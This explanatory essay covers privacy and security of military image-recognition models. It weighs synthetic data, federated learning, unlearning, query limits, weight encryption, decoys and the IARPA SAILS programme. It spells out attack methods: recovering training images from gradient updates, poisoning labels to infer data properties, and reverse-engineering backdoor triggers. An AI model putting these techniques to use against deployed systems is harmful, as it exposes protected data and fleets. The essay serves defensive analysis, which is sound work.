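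In the experiments by Stock and colleagues, artificial census records cut the attacker's accuracy from 91.5% to 61.5%, the best result of the three methods they tried on that data. The three methods lowered the model's performance by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. The attacker still did better than guessing, probably because the team generated the artificial records from the real ones and kept much of their make-up. The team suggests deliberately altering the proportions when generating the records.

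Synthetic pictures have the same problem. Engineers make them realistic by copying the real camera's height, blur and colours, which the model may then reveal. An image generator trained on secret photographs may also have memorised some of them. Synthetic data also does not hide the list of categories.

A model can also learn quirks of the artificial images that real ones lack, so the army would need real photographs to check the model's accuracy. The army's test set has too few bridge-layers for that, so the engineers would need more footage of them, which they had hoped to avoid collecting, before they could tell whether synthetic training had helped.

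### Training across sites without pooling the data

In federated learning, several sites train one model together while each keeps its own images. A server sends the current model to every site, each site calculates an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* observes that this seems at first glance to be a perfect fit for privacy, since no site shares its data. It does remove the single large folder that an intruder could copy.

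However, an adversary can sometimes recover the images from the updates. Suppose each unit in a layer multiplies every input x by its own weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. For a single image, the gradient for w equals the unit's error signal times x, and the gradient for b equals the error signal alone. Dividing the gradient for w by the gradient for b therefore gives x exactly. If the gradients for two weights are 0.10 and 0.35 and the gradient for b is 0.5, the inputs were 0.2 and 0.7. When the layer receives the image directly, those inputs are its pixel values.

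Updates based on many images blend them together, and most image models don't start with a fully connected layer, so real attackers usually have to search for images that would produce the same update instead of calculating them directly. The label is often easier to recover because, in the last layer of a typical classifier trained on one image, only the correct category has a negative bias gradient.

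A participant can also infer general properties of the others' data from their updates, as Melis and others did in work described by Stock and colleagues. AI4S-PPFL (2026), a research project that includes Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, also found that updates can leak sensitive information, and developed a method based on differential privacy to reduce the leakage. In *Differential Privacy* (2025), which studies attacks on such updates, DP-SGD at ε = 8 lowered one pre-trained model's accuracy from 88.6% to 84.4%.

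Federated learning might suit allies who don't want to share their footage, provided they trust one another not to analyse the updates. It offers little protection against an enemy who captures a drone, because the enemy gets the finished model however the allies trained it.

### Removing data from a trained model

An ally might withdraw its footage, or an official might classify photographs, after the army has trained a model on them. The reliable solution is to delete the images and retrain the model from the start. This might take a few days of computing and testing for a small vehicle detector, but could cost millions for a large language model. Researchers therefore look for ways to adjust the existing weights instead, which they call machine unlearning.

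The natural test is to run a membership attack like LiRA on the adjusted model, but passing shows only that this attack failed. A different attack might still succeed. The property-removal experiments by Stock and colleagues had a different goal, but they found that models that completely resisted one attack still revealed the property to another.

Removal also doesn't affect copies the army no longer controls. An enemy that already has the old model could compare it with the model from a newer drone, and the differences might even reveal what the army wanted to hide.

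### Simple measures, and what capture does to them

Some of the cheapest protections limit what a user sees. They are useful against a curious ally or a dishonest operator, but many of them depend on software around the model, and an enemy who has the weights can run the model without it.

| Measure | Against someone who can only query the model | Once an enemy has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Code numbers instead of category names | Hides the names | Fails for any vehicle the enemy has pictures of |
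| Software merges categories before display | Hides the finer categories | Fails |
| Labellers merge categories before training | Hides the finer categories | Mostly holds |
| No confidence scores | Makes many attacks harder | Fails |
| Limit on queries | Stops attacks that need many | Fails |
| Separate model for each clearance level | Works if access control works | Holds for data the captured model never used |
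| Encrypted weights, key erased | No effect | Can prevent the enemy from reading them at all |

The enemy can quickly work out what a code number stands for by showing the model a picture of a tank, for example, and seeing which number it returns. A category's meaning would stay hidden only if the enemy had no idea what pictures to show the model.

A query limit works only if it is lower than the number of queries an attack needs. Stock and colleagues cite a method for inferring properties of the training data that needs several hundred queries, so a limit of 50 would block it. That limit wouldn't stop someone checking whether one photograph was in the training data, since that can take a single query. They also describe a method that combines leakage with poisoning. An attacker who controls part of the training data gives the same wrong label to every example with a certain property, then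 counts how often the finished model produces that label. A dishonest labeller working for a contractor would be well placed to try this.

If the army trains a separate model for each set of access permissions, it doesn't have to stop a model from revealing restricted information to the wrong person. An analyst without access to Chinese material gets a model that was not trained on any. However, the army must train, test and update every version, and the versions trained on less data will be less accurate.

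Encryption is the only measure in the table meant to keep the weights from an enemy who has the drone. The drone must decrypt the model to use it, so the key has to be on board during the flight. Storing the key permanently next to the encrypted file would protect very little. It is safer to load it at launch and hold it only in memory that loses its contents without power, or in a chip designed to resist tampering. Erasing a short key takes a fraction of a second, but wiping a whole disk takes much longer and might not finish before a crash.

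It is hard to judge from public cases whether these precautions work in battle. Ukrainian investigators reportedly found the Molniya's computer unencrypted. Russia apparently failed to get the Hornet's software, but nobody has established why. Even with encryption, an enemy can still learn from what a drone attacks.

### Decoys and planted records

An army could also try to mislead an enemy who gains access, though for military training data this is better treated as a proposal than an established protection. The invented army could add a seventh category, such as river ferries, and train the model on a few hundred pictures of them. An enemy with the weights might then conclude that the army expected to meet ferries. But the model would use some of its capacity to recognise ferries and might mistake a bridge-layer for one. The drone's software would also have to suppress ferry detections,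 and an enemy who read that software could spot the trick.

Planted records can help detect theft. An army could give each labelling firm a few pictures of a vehicle that doesn't exist, with a different design for each firm. If a rival's analysts mentioned one of the designs, the army would know which firm had leaked. But a rival could steal the data without ever mentioning a design, so silence wouldn't prove that the data were safe.

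Training the model on planted pictures could help the army prove that a rival had copied it, because the copy would respond to them in the same unusual way. But a secret pattern that triggers a fixed response is also a backdoor. AFCEA describes how researchers in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, reverse engineer such triggers from the model. An enemy who did the same might find a pattern that reliably confuses every drone in the fleet.

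### SAILS

In 2018 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, planned a programme on these problems called Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS). According to Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019), the draft call for proposals listed three threats: reconstructing training data from outputs, revealing statistical facts about a dataset, and testing whether a particular example was in it. In Biometric Update's *IARPA expands research on protecting AI systems from tampering*, Stacey Dixon, then the agency's director, asked how to ensure that nobody could take a finished algorithm and recreate the faces in its database.

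Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* describes a programme planned to run from November 2019 to December 2021 and cover speech, text and images. Teams would have to defend against attackers who had a model's weights and attackers who could only query it. IARPA would test the defences with published attacks and compare them with the best existing ones, and teams had to preserve accuracy and speed. The announcement focused mainly on model inversion and membership inference, which concern individuals, and less on the general facts that an army may care about more.

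It is unclear what SAILS produced, or whether IARPA funded it. IARPA's *Our Programs* describes results from TrojAI, which the agency announced alongside SAILS, but doesn't mention SAILS. The page covers only a selection of about 90 programmes, so the omission is weak evidence that SAILS failed.

The problem was still unsolved in 2025. ExecutiveGov (2025) quotes IARPA's director, Rick Muller, asking how to make sure that language models trained on classified data don't "spew out that data if you ask them nicely". Even a successful SAILS might not have solved the problem, because its planners wrote the call before chatbots based on large language models were widely used.

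### A choice for the six-category drone

The invented army can't afford every protection, and its most likely technical leak is the capture of a drone that lands intact. An enemy who reads the weights can run the model on their own pictures, and would soon notice that it often misses bridge-layers. No form of private training prevents this, because private training hides traces of particular photographs, while the enemy is measuring what the model does.

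Differential privacy is a poor choice here because it would mainly stop the enemy confirming that the army had used a photograph the enemy already had, and it would probably reduce accuracy most for bridge-layers. Merging the bridge-layer and tank labels before training would hide the bridge-layer category, but operators would lose the warning they wanted of a river crossing.

Encrypting the weights and erasing the key is a better start, but it won't be enough alone, because every drone carries the same model and the enemy needs only one failure. Suppose 20 drones a year come down in one piece. If the protection fails on one in ten, and the failures are independent, the chance that the enemy recovers the model from at least one drone that year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it fails on one in a hundred, the chance is still about 18%.

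The army should also spend money on fixing the weakness it is trying to hide. It could film another 20 bridge-layers at three sites in summer and winter, and keep the footage of several of them out of training for use in testing. The model would depend less on the concrete apron, single pictures would probably leave fainter traces in the weights, and an enemy who read the weights would find less to exploit. The filming would take weeks of range time, and 20 bridge-layers may be a large part of what the army owns.

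Replacing the category names on the drone with code numbers costs almost nothing and might delay an enemy who recovers the software but not a working model. The encryption is cheap to buy, but crews have to load a key before every launch. A brief loss of power in flight would erase the key, and the drone could not recognise anything unless the operator could resend the key by radio.
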